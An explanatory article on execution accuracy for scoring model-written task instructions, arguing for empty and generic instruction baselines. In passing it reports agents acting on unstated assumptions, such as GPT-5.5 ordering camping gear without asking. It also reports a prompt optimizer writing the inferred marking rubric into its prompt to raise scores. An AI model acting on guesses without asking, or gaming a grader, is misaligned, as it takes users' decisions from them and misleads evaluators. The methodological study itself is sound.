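# Empty-instruction baselines and the executor's prior knowledge in execution-accuracy scores

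## How execution accuracy scores a description of a task

Execution accuracy measures how good a written description of a task is. A language model applies the description to new inputs, and the score is the share of its answers that are correct. The method suits descriptions that another language model has written, because there can be thousands of them and a program can score them without a person reading any.

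For example, a model might be shown five pairs of words, such as "dog" and "dogs" or "box" and "boxes", and asked for the instruction that connects the first word of each pair to the second. It writes "Write the plural form of the given word." A second model then gets that instruction and the word "cat", without the five pairs. If it answers "cats", the instruction earns a point. The second model gets the same instruction with 99 other nouns, and if it gives the right plural for 92 of the 100, the instruction scores 92%.

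The writer of the sentence, whether a model or a person, is the *describer*. The model that acts on the sentence is the *executor*. The sentence itself is the *description*, or the *instruction* when it sits in an executor's prompt. Solved pairs in a prompt are *demonstrations*; a prompt that contains some is few-shot, and a prompt with none is zero-shot. For a description $d$, an executor $E$, and $N$ held-out inputs $x_n$ with correct outputs $y_n$, the execution accuracy of $d$ is

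$$\mathrm{EA}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{Score}\big(E(d, x_n),\; y_n\big).$$

Score is the marking rule. In the simplest version it gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, and the formula is then an ordinary percentage. The description enters the formula in one place only, inside the executor's answer, so the number also depends on the executor, the marking rule and the choice of inputs. (Research on database queries uses the same name for another measure, which Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, define as the share of model-written queries that return the same result as a reference query.)

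### The benchmark behind the metric

*Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) introduced the metric and a benchmark of 24 tasks. Some tasks involve spelling, such as extracting the first letter of a word. Others involve negating a sentence, adding two numbers, translating into German, or judging whether a film review is positive.

For each task, the authors split the data into two pools. From the first, they drew 100 random sets of five demonstrations and put each set in a prompt. The prompt said that a friend had received an instruction and five inputs and had written an output for each. It then listed the input-output pairs and ended with "the instruction was", which the describer completed, giving 100 descriptions per task. The second pool supplied the held-out items. Most tasks had 100, but some had less data (the task of naming what several objects have in common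 had 16 items). A typical task score therefore averages about 10,000 answers from the executor, one for each pairing of a description with a held-out item.

The describers were eight versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3: four sizes of the original and four of a later series trained to follow instructions. The largest model in the later series, InstructGPT, was also the executor for every description, including its own. Honovich and colleagues acknowledged that this could favour InstructGPT's wording. They used it anyway because no other model they tried in preliminary experiments followed instructions as well.

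Averaged over the tasks, InstructGPT's descriptions scored 43.6, the largest original GPT-3's scored 6.5, and the six smaller models' scored between 3.2 and 8.8. Descriptions by people who had seen the same puzzle scored 66.4. The paper's headline figure, that InstructGPT reached 65.7% of human performance, is 43.6 divided by 66.4.

A second group of people wrote the *gold* descriptions, up to ten per task, and the authors checked each by hand and discarded any that described the task incorrectly. The gold score estimates the highest score the executor can reach with a correct description. On some tasks, though, the unchecked human descriptions scored higher than the gold ones, which the authors attribute to variance in the executor.

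A program scored most tasks by exact match, converting the first sentence of the executor's output to lower case and comparing it with the right answer. Several tasks had looser criteria. For rhymes, any word in the right rhyming group counted. For judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, "same", "yes" and "true" were all acceptable. For rewriting a sentence in formal language, the score was the word overlap between the output and a reference answer, so an executor that returns the input almost unchanged can still get partial credit.

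Other researchers soon adopted the metric and still use it. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) scores each item as right or wrong and uses the metric to select instructions in APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), a program that proposes many instructions and keeps the one with the highest score. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) reports an average of 60.04% for APE's instructions and 63.23% after further optimisation on the same 24 tasks, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as executor. Some of the tasks have become too easy to separate good methods. *FedPOB* (2025) lists scores of 100% for several competing methods on subtraction and on extracting a first letter.

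### Why execute a description at all

The older way to grade a generated text is to compare it with a reference. Honovich and colleagues also did this with BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations to measure how close two texts are. They took the best match among the gold descriptions to allow for different wordings of the same idea.

Scoring an instruction by its similarity to reference instructions can reward one that doesn't specify a task, however many references are used. GPT-3 often produced sentences such as "Write an output for every input", which is phrased like an instruction but doesn't identify a task. This phrasing overlaps with that of real instructions, which raises the sentence's BERTScore. Unlike most generated text, however, an instruction can be carried out, so Honovich and colleagues argued that its correctness can be measured directly by using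 it as a prompt and checking the answers.

Execution can expose an ambiguous description that a charitable reader would accept. On the antonym task, InstructGPT wrote "Reverse the input" in 60% of cases and "Reverse the word" in another 11%. A charitable reader might take these to mean reversing the word's meaning, but the executor spelled the words backwards.

A third, newer option is to have a model judge the description directly. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides, yes or no, whether a description matches a reference rule such as "the antonym of the word". No executor runs the task, so lucky guesses can't inflate the score. However, someone has to write a correct rule for every task, and the score is only as reliable as the judge's comparison of the description with the rule.

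### The missing floor

Honovich and colleagues claimed that execution accuracy is robust to instructions with no content, and that GPT-3's outputs typically score very low on it. Their results are mostly consistent with this, as GPT-3's descriptions scored below 10% on 20 of the 24 tasks.

However, this support is indirect, because GPT-3's outputs were a mixture that varied from task to task, and the authors did not test one contentless sentence on all 24. There were also three exceptions where GPT-3's descriptions came close to the human score (formal rewriting, picking the cause out of two sentences, and turning active sentences into passive ones). The authors attributed the first two to lenient marking and the third to an executor that was right for the wrong reasons. The claim also covers only one zero-shot executor from 2022. A stronger model, or one given demonstrations in its prompt,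 may do far better with an empty sentence.

A run with the description deleted and the rest of the prompt unchanged would settle the matter, but the paper reports none. Its two reference scores, human and gold, both come from task descriptions that people wrote, so they show how high a score can go but not what the score would be without a description. The paper does include runs with demonstrations and no instruction, to confirm that a model could infer the tasks, but these used a different prompt from the one used for scoring.

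Suppose a description has an execution accuracy of 80%. It has added 5 points if the same executor scores 75% on the same items without it, but 75 points if the executor scores only 5% without it. The *executor prior* is whatever lets the executor answer correctly without the description, namely its training and every cue in the rest of the prompt. The *gain* is the score with the description minus the score with a named baseline.

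Honovich and colleagues expected correct instructions to score highly when the executor is powerful enough, which seems right. But people who use the metric usually want to infer from a high score that the instruction is correct, and that inference fails whenever the executor could have done the task without the instruction.

The baseline doesn't matter for ranking two descriptions of the same task, given to the same executor on the same items, because subtracting it lowers both scores equally. It does matter for claims about a single description, for comparisons between tasks or executors, and for ratios. The 65.7% figure is calculated as if a worthless description would score zero. If an empty instruction had scored 20 on average (an invented number), InstructGPT's descriptions would have added 23.6 points and people's descriptions 46.4, a ratio of 51%.

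*Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports real scores of this kind. The researchers trained a model to write instructions for classification tasks, then gave the instructions to a separate, frozen executor and measured its macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and gives every label equal weight. They also tested a prompt that only told the executor to classify the input and listed the permitted labels. With Llama-3.1-8B as executor, and 100 examples for the methods that learn from examples, the average scores over 90 datasets were 0.253 for the label-only prompt, 0.288 for APE and 0.405 for the trained model. APE's raw score is about seven tenths of the trained model's, but its gain over the label-only prompt is less than a quarter as large (0.035 against 0.152).

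Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure a description's value by the number of extra demonstrations a model would need to reach the same error without it.

### The baselines

Researchers have tried several replacements for the description, mostly while studying whether models follow instructions. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) compared proper instructions with no instruction, a remark about boiling fish flakes for stock, and questions from other tasks, such as whether the text was sports news. *InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used an empty instruction and a set of generic ones. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (Yin, Vig and colleagues, 2023) shuffled the words of task definitions, and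 *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) reduced the definitions of classification tasks to the permitted answers.

| Baseline | What replaces the description | What this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty instruction (also null instruction) | Nothing | The whole description |
| Generic instruction | A text that fits any task, such as "Complete the following task" | Everything about the particular task; a request remains |
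| Label-only instruction | A list of the permitted answers | Everything except the answer options |
| Shuffled instruction | The description's own words in random order | Word order and the meaning that depends on it |
| Irrelevant instruction | A fluent text that asks for no task | The request and the task; ordinary prose remains |
| Wrong-task instruction (some papers say misleading) | A clear instruction for a different task | The right task, with a rival in its place |

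An "empty" instruction can mean different prompts. With the null instruction, the executor in Ajith and colleagues' few-shot tests still receives the demonstrations, while in their zero-shot tests it receives only the unanswered item. Yin and colleagues' version with no definition still contains two demonstrations. An "empty" score from one paper is therefore a poor substitute for running the baseline on one's own prompt. Xiao and colleagues' prompt lists the permitted labels after every instruction, whichever method wrote it. Their label-only baseline is thus almost an empty instruction, because it differs from the full prompt by the generated text and the words "Classify the Input".

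Another difference is that Yin and colleagues, and Kung and Peng in their main experiments, retrained their models on the altered definitions before testing them. Their scores reflect what a model can learn to do with a shuffled or stripped text. Checking an execution score is simpler, because only the description changes and the executor, the items and the marking rule stay the same.

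## How an executor can work out the task without a description

A useful check before running any baseline is to print the exact prompt the executor receives for one held-out item, delete the description, and list everything that remains, noting which tasks each part would fit. The remaining text often includes a system message, field names such as "Review:", the input itself, a list of permitted answers, demonstrations, and the words just before the answer. The list should also include the marking code, because a lenient rule can reward an executor that hasn't identified the task, and the origin of the test items, because the executor may have seen them, with their answers, during training.

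The 24 tasks of Honovich and colleagues are good practice for this audit because their demonstrations carry only the field names "Input:" and "Output:", so most of the cues are in the inputs and the marking.

### Cues in the inputs, the template and the marking

An input in the sum task is two numbers separated by a space, such as "22 10". An executor with no instruction might well add them, but inputs in the subtraction task look the same ("32 22"), so an executor that adds by default would score nearly full marks on the first task and almost nothing on the second. The word-in-context task is easier to guess because its input is two sentences and a word they share, and there isn't much to do with that except compare the word's meanings. Another task gives a sentence followed by a letter in square brackets, and the right answer is the list of words that start with that letter.

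At the other extreme, seven of the 24 tasks take their inputs from the same list of common English nouns: first letter, second letter, spelling a word out, plurals, and translation into German, Spanish and French. An input such as "cat" doesn't show which of these tasks is intended, so no executor could do well on all seven without a description. It could still do well on one or two if it has a default response to a single noun.

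Defaults like this can score higher than a real attempt at a description. The passive-voice task uses simple active sentences such as "The artist introduced the scientist." GPT-3's most common description, in 24% of cases, was "The friend wrote the following output:", which names no task. The executor often put the sentence into the passive anyway. InstructGPT's descriptions nearly all said to reverse the order of the subject and the object, which is partly right, but they scored lower than GPT-3's.

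Field names can strongly affect an executor's accuracy. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced names such as "Article:" and "Answer:" with random strings of letters in six text-classification tasks, but kept the instruction and four demonstrations. Average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 15.5% for Llama 7B and from 81.6% to 68.2% for the larger Llama 33B. Lost information about the task does not explain all of this drop, because a field name also marks where the answer is due, which an executor needs for any task. When the researchers removed the field names completely, accuracy was 0% for every model, and it recovered once they restored the last name before the answer.

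The wording of the answers can also reveal the task. In the common-concept task, where the executor has to say what several objects share, the original answers usually contained phrases such as "They all have...". Honovich and colleagues removed these phrases from the demonstrations for this reason.

Answer options are a stronger cue. "Positive" and "negative" next to a film review leave little doubt about the task, and the benchmark's sentence-similarity labels, which run from "0 - definitely not" to "5 - perfectly", are nearly as clear. In the benchmark's zero-shot test, the executor sees such labels only if the description mentions them, but many other prompts include them with every item. Longer options can reveal even more. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models had to infer a multiple-choice question from its options alone. In one successful case, the original question was "Which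 is a fact about penguins?", and Phi wrote "Which of the following is a characteristic of penguins?"

An executor's training data can give it cues that don't appear in the prompt. The benchmark takes its film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, its word-in-context items from SuperGLUE, and its cause-and-effect pairs from BIG-bench, all of which are public. Honovich and colleagues also released their own data in 2022. A model trained on web text since then may have seen the items it is tested on, and a remembered answer gets the same execution score as one the executor worked out.

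An executor can also get partial credit for copying its input. The word-overlap score for formal rewriting is an F1 score: twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the output and the reference. If an executor copies "Please call once you get there" and the reference is "Please call upon your arrival", the texts share two words and contain eleven in total, so the copy scores 4/11, or 36%. Honovich and colleagues give three more pairs for this task, on which copying scores 0%, 22% and 60%. The average over the four is about 30%. For comparison, InstructGPT scored 56% on the task when it had five demonstrations to imitate.

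An executor can also score points under exact matching without knowing the task. The task of picking the cause from two sentences includes every held-out pair in both orders, so an executor that always copies the first sentence scores exactly 50%. Some scorers pick the most probable of the permitted labels, so an executor that never saw the labels still returns a valid one. On a two-label task with balanced answers, a blind guess is then right half the time.

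### What demonstrations give away

An executor can get all of these cues from a single unanswered item. Solved examples make the task much easier to identify. Honovich and colleagues gave a model five demonstrations and a new input, with no instruction, and repeated this 100 times per task with different examples. They also asked five people per task to write the instruction after seeing five demonstrations.

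| Task | InstructGPT, five demonstrations | GPT-3, five demonstrations | People who described the task correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | 100 | 100 | 4 of 5 |
| Sum | 100 | 87 | 5 of 5 |
| Sentiment | 99 | 95 | 5 of 5 |
| Antonyms | 83 | 84 | 5 of 5 |
| Larger animal | 82 | 58 | 2 of 5 |
| Picking the cause | 82 | 47 | 5 of 5 |
| Second letter | 34 | 25 | 5 of 5 |
| Sentence similarity | 15 | 3 | 4 of 5 |

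InstructGPT scored above 80 on 15 of the 24 tasks. If an executor's prompt contains five demonstrations of one of these tasks, a description can add little, and even a bad one may score well. InstructGPT got 83% of antonyms right from examples alone. Although it took "Reverse the input" literally, it might still get some antonyms right if it were given examples along with a poor description.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Five examples are enough to identify the second-letter task, since all five people described it correctly. InstructGPT scored 100 at spelling out whole words, so I think its 34 on the second-letter task reflects a failure to recognise the task rather than an inability to perform it. Sentence similarity is different because a model that knows the task must still choose the right point on a six-point scale.

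The larger-animal task shows the reverse pattern. Only two of the five people described it correctly, but InstructGPT chose the right animal 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An executor can evidently work out a task from examples that many people would misdescribe. GPT-3 was close to chance on this task and on picking the cause, so how well an executor can work out the task from examples also depends on the model.

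These scores show which tasks the examples alone reveal, and they can't stand in for an empty-instruction run of the zero-shot test.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Demonstrations can help in two ways, which Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the general look of the inputs and the labels, and then answers from its training. Film reviews alongside the words "positive" and "negative" are enough for this, whichever label goes with which review. In task learning, the model picks up a new mapping from the pairs themselves, so the pairing has to be right. Under pure recognition, the probability of an answer $y$ to a test input depends on the example inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ only as two separate collections:

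$$p\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big).$$

Shuffling the labels among the inputs would then change nothing.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had already come close to testing this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the permitted set. They tested six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two methods of computing an answer, and counted these as 12 models. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, although the two largest language models ran on only six. In nearly all models, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

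Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered them by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points for models that predict the label directly from the input. When the researchers showed only inputs or only labels instead of pairs, the models generally did no better than with no demonstrations. Most of the benefit of demonstrations thus came from the kind of text, the set of labels and the layout, which are the same cues that an audit should list.

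The result is limited because Min and colleagues always took the most probable permitted label as the model's answer, so no model could lose points for an invalid one. The effect also varied across datasets, and in the most extreme case random labels lowered the score of the model GPT-J by nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases.

Pan and colleagues separated recognition from learning on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, Meta's OPT and the first LLaMA models. To isolate recognition, they labeled the examples at random. Accuracy stayed roughly the same as model size and the number of examples increased, and even the smallest GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. To isolate learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, drew a new assignment for each prompt, and removed all task wording from the template. Accuracy then rose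 with both model size and the number of examples, and with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well as they did with the real labels.

When a baseline is strong, the executor may have used the examples to recognise a task it could already do, or to learn the rule. Neither kind of success is evidence about the description, because the executor did not have it.

### Later evidence on the same distinction

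The models in those experiments are now old, and newer ones seem to be more affected by how inputs and labels are paired. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on demonstrations with flipped labels, where every positive review was labelled negative and every negative one positive. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given the same instruction each time, scored 90.4% on film reviews with no demonstrations, 92.5% after eight correct demonstrations, and 47.4% after eight flipped ones.

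Correct examples therefore raised this model's accuracy by only two points, but wrong ones roughly halved it. Its answers followed the flipped rule 52.6% of the time, which is close to chance, so it had not learned the new rule either. In 2022, GPT-J had lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label in the demonstrations was wrong. The prompts and marking differ too much for a precise comparison, but it is no longer safe to assume that labels barely matter.

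Researchers still disagree about whether small models can learn a flipped rule. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the tested models, including two with just over a billion parameters, learned one from demonstrations on tasks that involve understanding a given text.

Arbitrary labels don't fully isolate learning, because a model can still infer the task from the inputs. Film reviews labelled 0 and 1, for example, look like a sentiment task. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) made this objection to Pan and colleagues' method in *ICL CIPHERS*, and disguised the inputs instead by replacing a share of the vocabulary with other words. In one version, each replaced word always had the same substitute, so a model could work out the code from the examples. In the other, the substitute changed at random each time, so there was no code to find. The difference between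 the two scores is their estimate of learning.

The difference was positive in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but mostly small. On Amazon product reviews with 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% with the consistent code and 64.7% with the random one, while Gemma 2 scored 85.0% and 80.8%. Although the random code scrambled 60% of the vocabulary in these two-label tasks, the remaining words were apparently enough for Gemma to recognise the task and often answer correctly. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher with both codes, but the difference between them did not grow.

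Research on the internals of models also supports a distinction between task recognition and task learning. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) found different attention heads for each (attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text). The recognition heads align the model's internal state with the task, and the learning heads then move that state towards the right label.

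Executors are less reliable at working out the task when the input is audio. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tests models that take audio and text, including in a condition with no written task description. Without the description, most of the models still copied the output format from the examples, sometimes better than with it, but their performance on the task fell, even with several examples. An executor can therefore give answers in the right format without having worked out the task, which is a reason to record valid answers and correct answers separately.

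### Weighing candidate tasks

These observations fit a Bayesian account, which treats the executor as if it weighted a list of candidate tasks by how plausible each was beforehand and how well each fits the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for demonstrations. It argues that a model has to infer the hidden concept running through a long document to continue it coherently, and that it infers the concept shared by a set of examples in the same way. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) extends the idea to the two mechanisms above. When the examples closely match a task from training, the weights shift quickly to that task and the model needs no new skill.

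Let $t$ be a candidate task, $c$ everything in the prompt except the description, and $d$ the description. If $c$ and $d$ are independent once the task is fixed, then

$$P(t \mid c, d) \;\propto\; P(t)\; P(c \mid t)\; P(d \mid t).$$

The first factor is how plausible the task is before the prompt is taken into account, the second is how well the task fits the rest of the prompt, and the third is how well it fits the description. An empty instruction removes the third factor. The executor prior covers the first two factors and the executor's skill at each task.

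Suppose the input is "32 22" and only three tasks are possible. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The description "Subtract the second number from the first" is 50 times as likely to appear in a prompt for subtraction as in a prompt for either of the other two tasks.

| Candidate task | Weight without the description | Fit to the description | Product | Weight with the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
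| Add the numbers | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 6.5% |
| Subtract the second from the first | 0.20 | 50 | 10.00 | 92.6% |
| Write the larger number | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.9% |

Each new weight is the product divided by the total of the products, 10.80. Suppose also that the executor performs every task perfectly and chooses each one with probability equal to its weight. Its score on subtraction then rises from 20% to 92.6%, a gain of about 73 points. An equally clear description of addition, with the same factor of 50, would raise the addition score from 70% to 99.2%, a gain of about 29 points. The difference between the two gains comes entirely from the executor's initial tendency to add.

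The result also depends on how the executor picks its answer. If it always acts on the task with the highest weight, it adds when there is no description, so the subtraction description gains 100 points and the addition description gains nothing.

A demonstration in the prompt changes these weights only if it fits some tasks better than others. "7 0" with the answer "7" fits all three tasks equally, so it has no effect. "50 20" with the answer "30" fits only subtraction. If the other two tasks are each a hundredth as likely to produce that answer, the weight on subtraction rises to 96.2% without a description. Adding the description raises it to 99.9%, a gain of less than 4 points, compared with 73 without the demonstration.

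In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested how closely open models follow this arithmetic, using biased coins, for which the right weights are easy to calculate. Every model started out favouring heads. Telling a model in words how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on models without instruction training, which mostly kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the coin always or never landed on heads. Example flips worked better than words. Three flips clearly improved the models' estimates, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin. The models updated in a roughly Bayesian way, though they gave recent flips more weight, and most of the error came from their starting bias.

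If the same holds for ordinary tasks, demonstrations in an executor's prompt could outweigh the description that the test is supposed to score. That is far from certain, because a coin's bias is a number, unlike most descriptions. *BayesBench* (2026) also reports less orderly updating in a similar coin test. Models usually moved in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones frequently became far too confident. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a cue's effect on a score better than its size.

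It also leaves out tasks that were absent from the model's training. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small models from scratch on sequences such as rolls of biased dice, with each die as a task. On dice from training, a model's internal state was close to a weighted mixture of one direction per die, with approximately Bayesian weights, which resembles recognizing a known task. On new dice, a model trained on enough variety could still predict well, but through a process more like learning. It relied on running statistics of the rolls, held in a nearly separate part of its internal state. Yan and colleagues also found that 12 pretrained language models represent tasks in a similar way.

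The starting weights of current models are harder to measure, but there is some evidence on what these models do by default. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They left some requirements out of each prompt and checked whether the outputs still met them. In 41.1% of cases, the model guessed the omitted requirement, meaning that its outputs met it more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning that applies only in certain weather. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed more requirements than Llama 3.3 70B did. Models guessed 65.2% of the omitted requirements that came from prompts developers had actually written.

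These prompts still named the job, so the figures cover only the details of a task, not which task it is. They do suggest that a long, careful description can contain many sentences a current executor doesn't need. The defaults can also change between model versions. When OpenAI replaced one 2024 version of GPT-4o with the next, the model became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't ask for it. A baseline score therefore applies only to the model version that produced it, and the baseline must be rerun for each new version of the executor.

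## Running the empty and the generic instruction

The empty and generic baselines reuse the items and prompts of the main run, the one that includes the description. The procedure is short:

1. Save the exact prompt for every held-out item, with the description in it.
2. Copy each prompt and delete the description. Leave the system message, field names, demonstrations and input as they are.
3. Make another copy with a generic instruction where the description was.
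4. Run all three sets on the same version of the executor, with the same temperature, token limit and reasoning settings.
5. Extract and mark the answers with the same code.
6. Repeat all the runs several times and keep the raw outputs.

The repeats are necessary even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word and should in principle give the same output each time. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) scored an unchanged prompt repeatedly at this setting, and the score moved by about 0.7 points within a day and by 2.8 points between days. If the empty run is made a week after the main run, a worthless description could therefore appear to gain nearly 3 points, so the runs belong on the same day. Yang and Li also found that commercial gateways, which pass requests on to model providers, silently switched to other models during outages. They caught this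 by recording the model name returned with every response.

Agents can leave files behind, so each run also needs a fresh environment. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) used one for every run and ran each task three times per condition.

### Deciding what to delete

The description often follows a label. Zhou and colleagues use "Instruction:", so deleting only the description leaves the label with nothing after it. The executor might then produce a comment on the gap or an instruction to fill it. Ajith and colleagues avoided this because their prompts begin with the instruction itself. With a labelled template, it seems best to keep the label in the main empty run, so that only one thing changes, and to add a run without it if the raw outputs show that the gap affected the executor's responses.

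A placeholder has a similar problem. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced an agent's task with "xxxx" and left the history, available actions and operating instructions unchanged. The researchers chose an unreadable string to make the absence of a task explicit. Deleting the task doesn't signal its absence in this way, so a score with "xxxx" can't substitute for a score with an empty instruction.

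Other parts of the prompt may refer to the instruction, and a line such as "Follow the instruction above" makes no sense once it is gone. In the study of agent skills, which are files of written guidance for an agent, the condition without skills also dropped the request to consult them. That is sensible, but the gain from skills then includes the effect of the request, so a report should list everything that was removed. Calling the prompt "empty" isn't enough, because the "empty" starting prompts in *Optimizing LLM-Based Multi-Agent System with Textual Feedback* (2025) still contained some basic context.

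If the system message is fixed and the description sits in the user's message, the empty run keeps the system message. If the system message already names the task ("You are a sentiment classifier"), the empty run includes that help, and the gain is what the description adds to it. This is the right comparison for a product that always uses that system message. To judge the description alone, it is better to use a neutral system message in every run.

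Sometimes the instruction is in the system message, as it was when Zhou and Ou calculated the probability of the right answers, with the input in the user's message. Deleting the system message may not leave the prompt empty, because some chat templates, including the one for the Qwen2.5 models they used, insert a default system message if the caller supplies none. The "empty" prompt then tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. Supplying an explicitly blank system message prevents this.

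It is harder to decide whether the baseline should include rules about the form of the answer. In the description "Decide whether the review is positive or negative. Answer with one word.", the second sentence gives no information about the task, but an executor without it may write "This review is positive", which fails an exact match with "positive". If the baseline omits both sentences, the gain from adding the description reflects both the information about the task and the information about which answer format the scorer accepts.

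One workable rule is to remove any format rule the describer wrote, since it is part of the description, and keep any that the experimenter's template adds to every prompt. The cleaner design is to put a neutral rule, such as "Give only the answer", in the template for all runs, so that no description scores higher just because it includes a format rule. "Answer positive or negative" would not be neutral, because it reveals the task.

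In one of Yang and Li's tests on gpt-6, a prompt optimizer worked out parts of the marking rubric from its own failures and wrote them into the prompt. Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of the optimizer's gain to this.

Some studies deliberately keep a short task description in the baseline. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) compared full guidelines for human annotators with a minimal prompt containing a brief task instruction, the entities to mark and the output format. The full guidelines substantially improved results over the minimal prompt with every model and on every dataset, but this comparison doesn't show how well the models would have done with no instruction.

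### Keeping the demonstrations in

If the prompt being scored contains demonstrations, the baseline must contain them too. Comparing a description plus five examples with a bare item credits the description with everything the examples contributed. InstructGPT scores 83% on antonyms from five examples alone, so adding a description can gain at most 17 points, however badly the model would do on a bare word.

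All three runs should also use the same examples in the same order. Ajith and colleagues varied the choice of examples 16 times, then their order 16 times, and measured how much accuracy changed. For prompts with no instruction on AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, the standard deviation was 6.7 points for the choice of examples and 6.0 for their order. Most of the differences they found between instructions in few-shot prompts were smaller than that, so using different examples in two runs could easily produce a false gain or hide a real one. It is better to draw several sets of examples and use each set in all three runs.

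### Why an empty run can score too low

A low score without the description usually means the executor couldn't tell what the task was. But an executor can also lose marks for responding reasonably to an odd prompt, and then the empty run understates the executor prior.

The executor may just continue the text. A base model, which has only learned to predict what comes next, may follow a film review with another film review. Chat models have a different difficulty, because they are trained largely on questions and requests, and a bare fragment is neither. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) first tested both kinds of model on passages to complete, then retested 21 of the chat models with their own chat templates and an explicit question, because the first format might have put them at a disadvantage. An empty run should also use the chat template, but it can't include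 an explicit question, because that would describe the task.

The executor may also ask what the user wants. That is a good response to the message "cat", but it scores zero. It is hard to say how often current models would ask. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* found that agents often kept acting when their task was "xxxx", sometimes after noting that the task was missing, though those agents had a history of earlier actions to continue from. *EA-Bench* (2026) describes several agents that filled in a missing fact themselves. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to buy camping equipment without knowing whether a friend's promised supplies counted. It decided that they didn't, ordered four sleeping pads without asking, and failed a test it had passed when the instructions were complete. These cases illustrate a failure and don't show how common it is, but they suggest that a current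 executor may guess a task where a person would ask.

The third possibility is a correct answer in a form that the marker scores as wrong. Under the exact-match rule of Honovich and colleagues, an executor that is given "22 10" and writes "22 + 10 = 32" gets no credit, although it has found both the task and the answer. If it writes "Sure! The sum is 32", the marker scores only the first sentence, "sure!".

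The scoring method can also make an empty run score too high. Zhou and colleagues noticed that an executor gets nearly full marks on the rhyming task by repeating the input, because every word rhymes with itself. An executor that repeats a lone word when given no instruction would therefore score highly on this task.

The raw outputs show which of these happened, and reading 50 of them is often enough to see the pattern. *AgentHabit* (2026) sorts the ways agents handle missing information into categories that would suit this purpose. An agent can ask and wait, ask while going ahead, go ahead on stated assumptions, go ahead on unstated assumptions, or leave out the part it can't do. An empty run needs one more category, for right answers that the marker rejected.

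Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executor scores 90 out of 100 with the description and 10 without it. A reader then finds the right answer in another 2 of the outputs produced with the description and another 30 of those produced without it. A more lenient marker would score the runs 92 and 40, reducing the gain from 80 points to 52. The other 28 points came from the form of the answers. Both gains are legitimate, but only the smaller one measures whether the description identifies the task. The lenient marker has to score both runs, since using it only on the empty run would make the description look worse than it is.

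### What the generic instruction adds

A generic instruction prevents some of these failures in advance. It tells the executor that there is a task and that an answer is due, so the executor has less reason to ask a question or carry on the text. It reveals nothing about which task it is. With $g$ for the generic instruction and $\varnothing$ for the empty one, the gain over the empty run splits into two parts:

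$$\mathrm{EA}(d) - \mathrm{EA}(\varnothing) = \big[\mathrm{EA}(d) - \mathrm{EA}(g)\big] + \big[\mathrm{EA}(g) - \mathrm{EA}(\varnothing)\big].$$

The second bracket is what a request for any task at all would have added. The first is what this particular description adds to such a request. A report that has only the empty run credits the description with both. A report that has only the generic run can't show how far the executor gets on the rest of the prompt alone, and its result depends on the wording of one arbitrary sentence. Running both costs one extra pass over the items. (Which gain to treat as the main result is a matter for the later section on calculation.)

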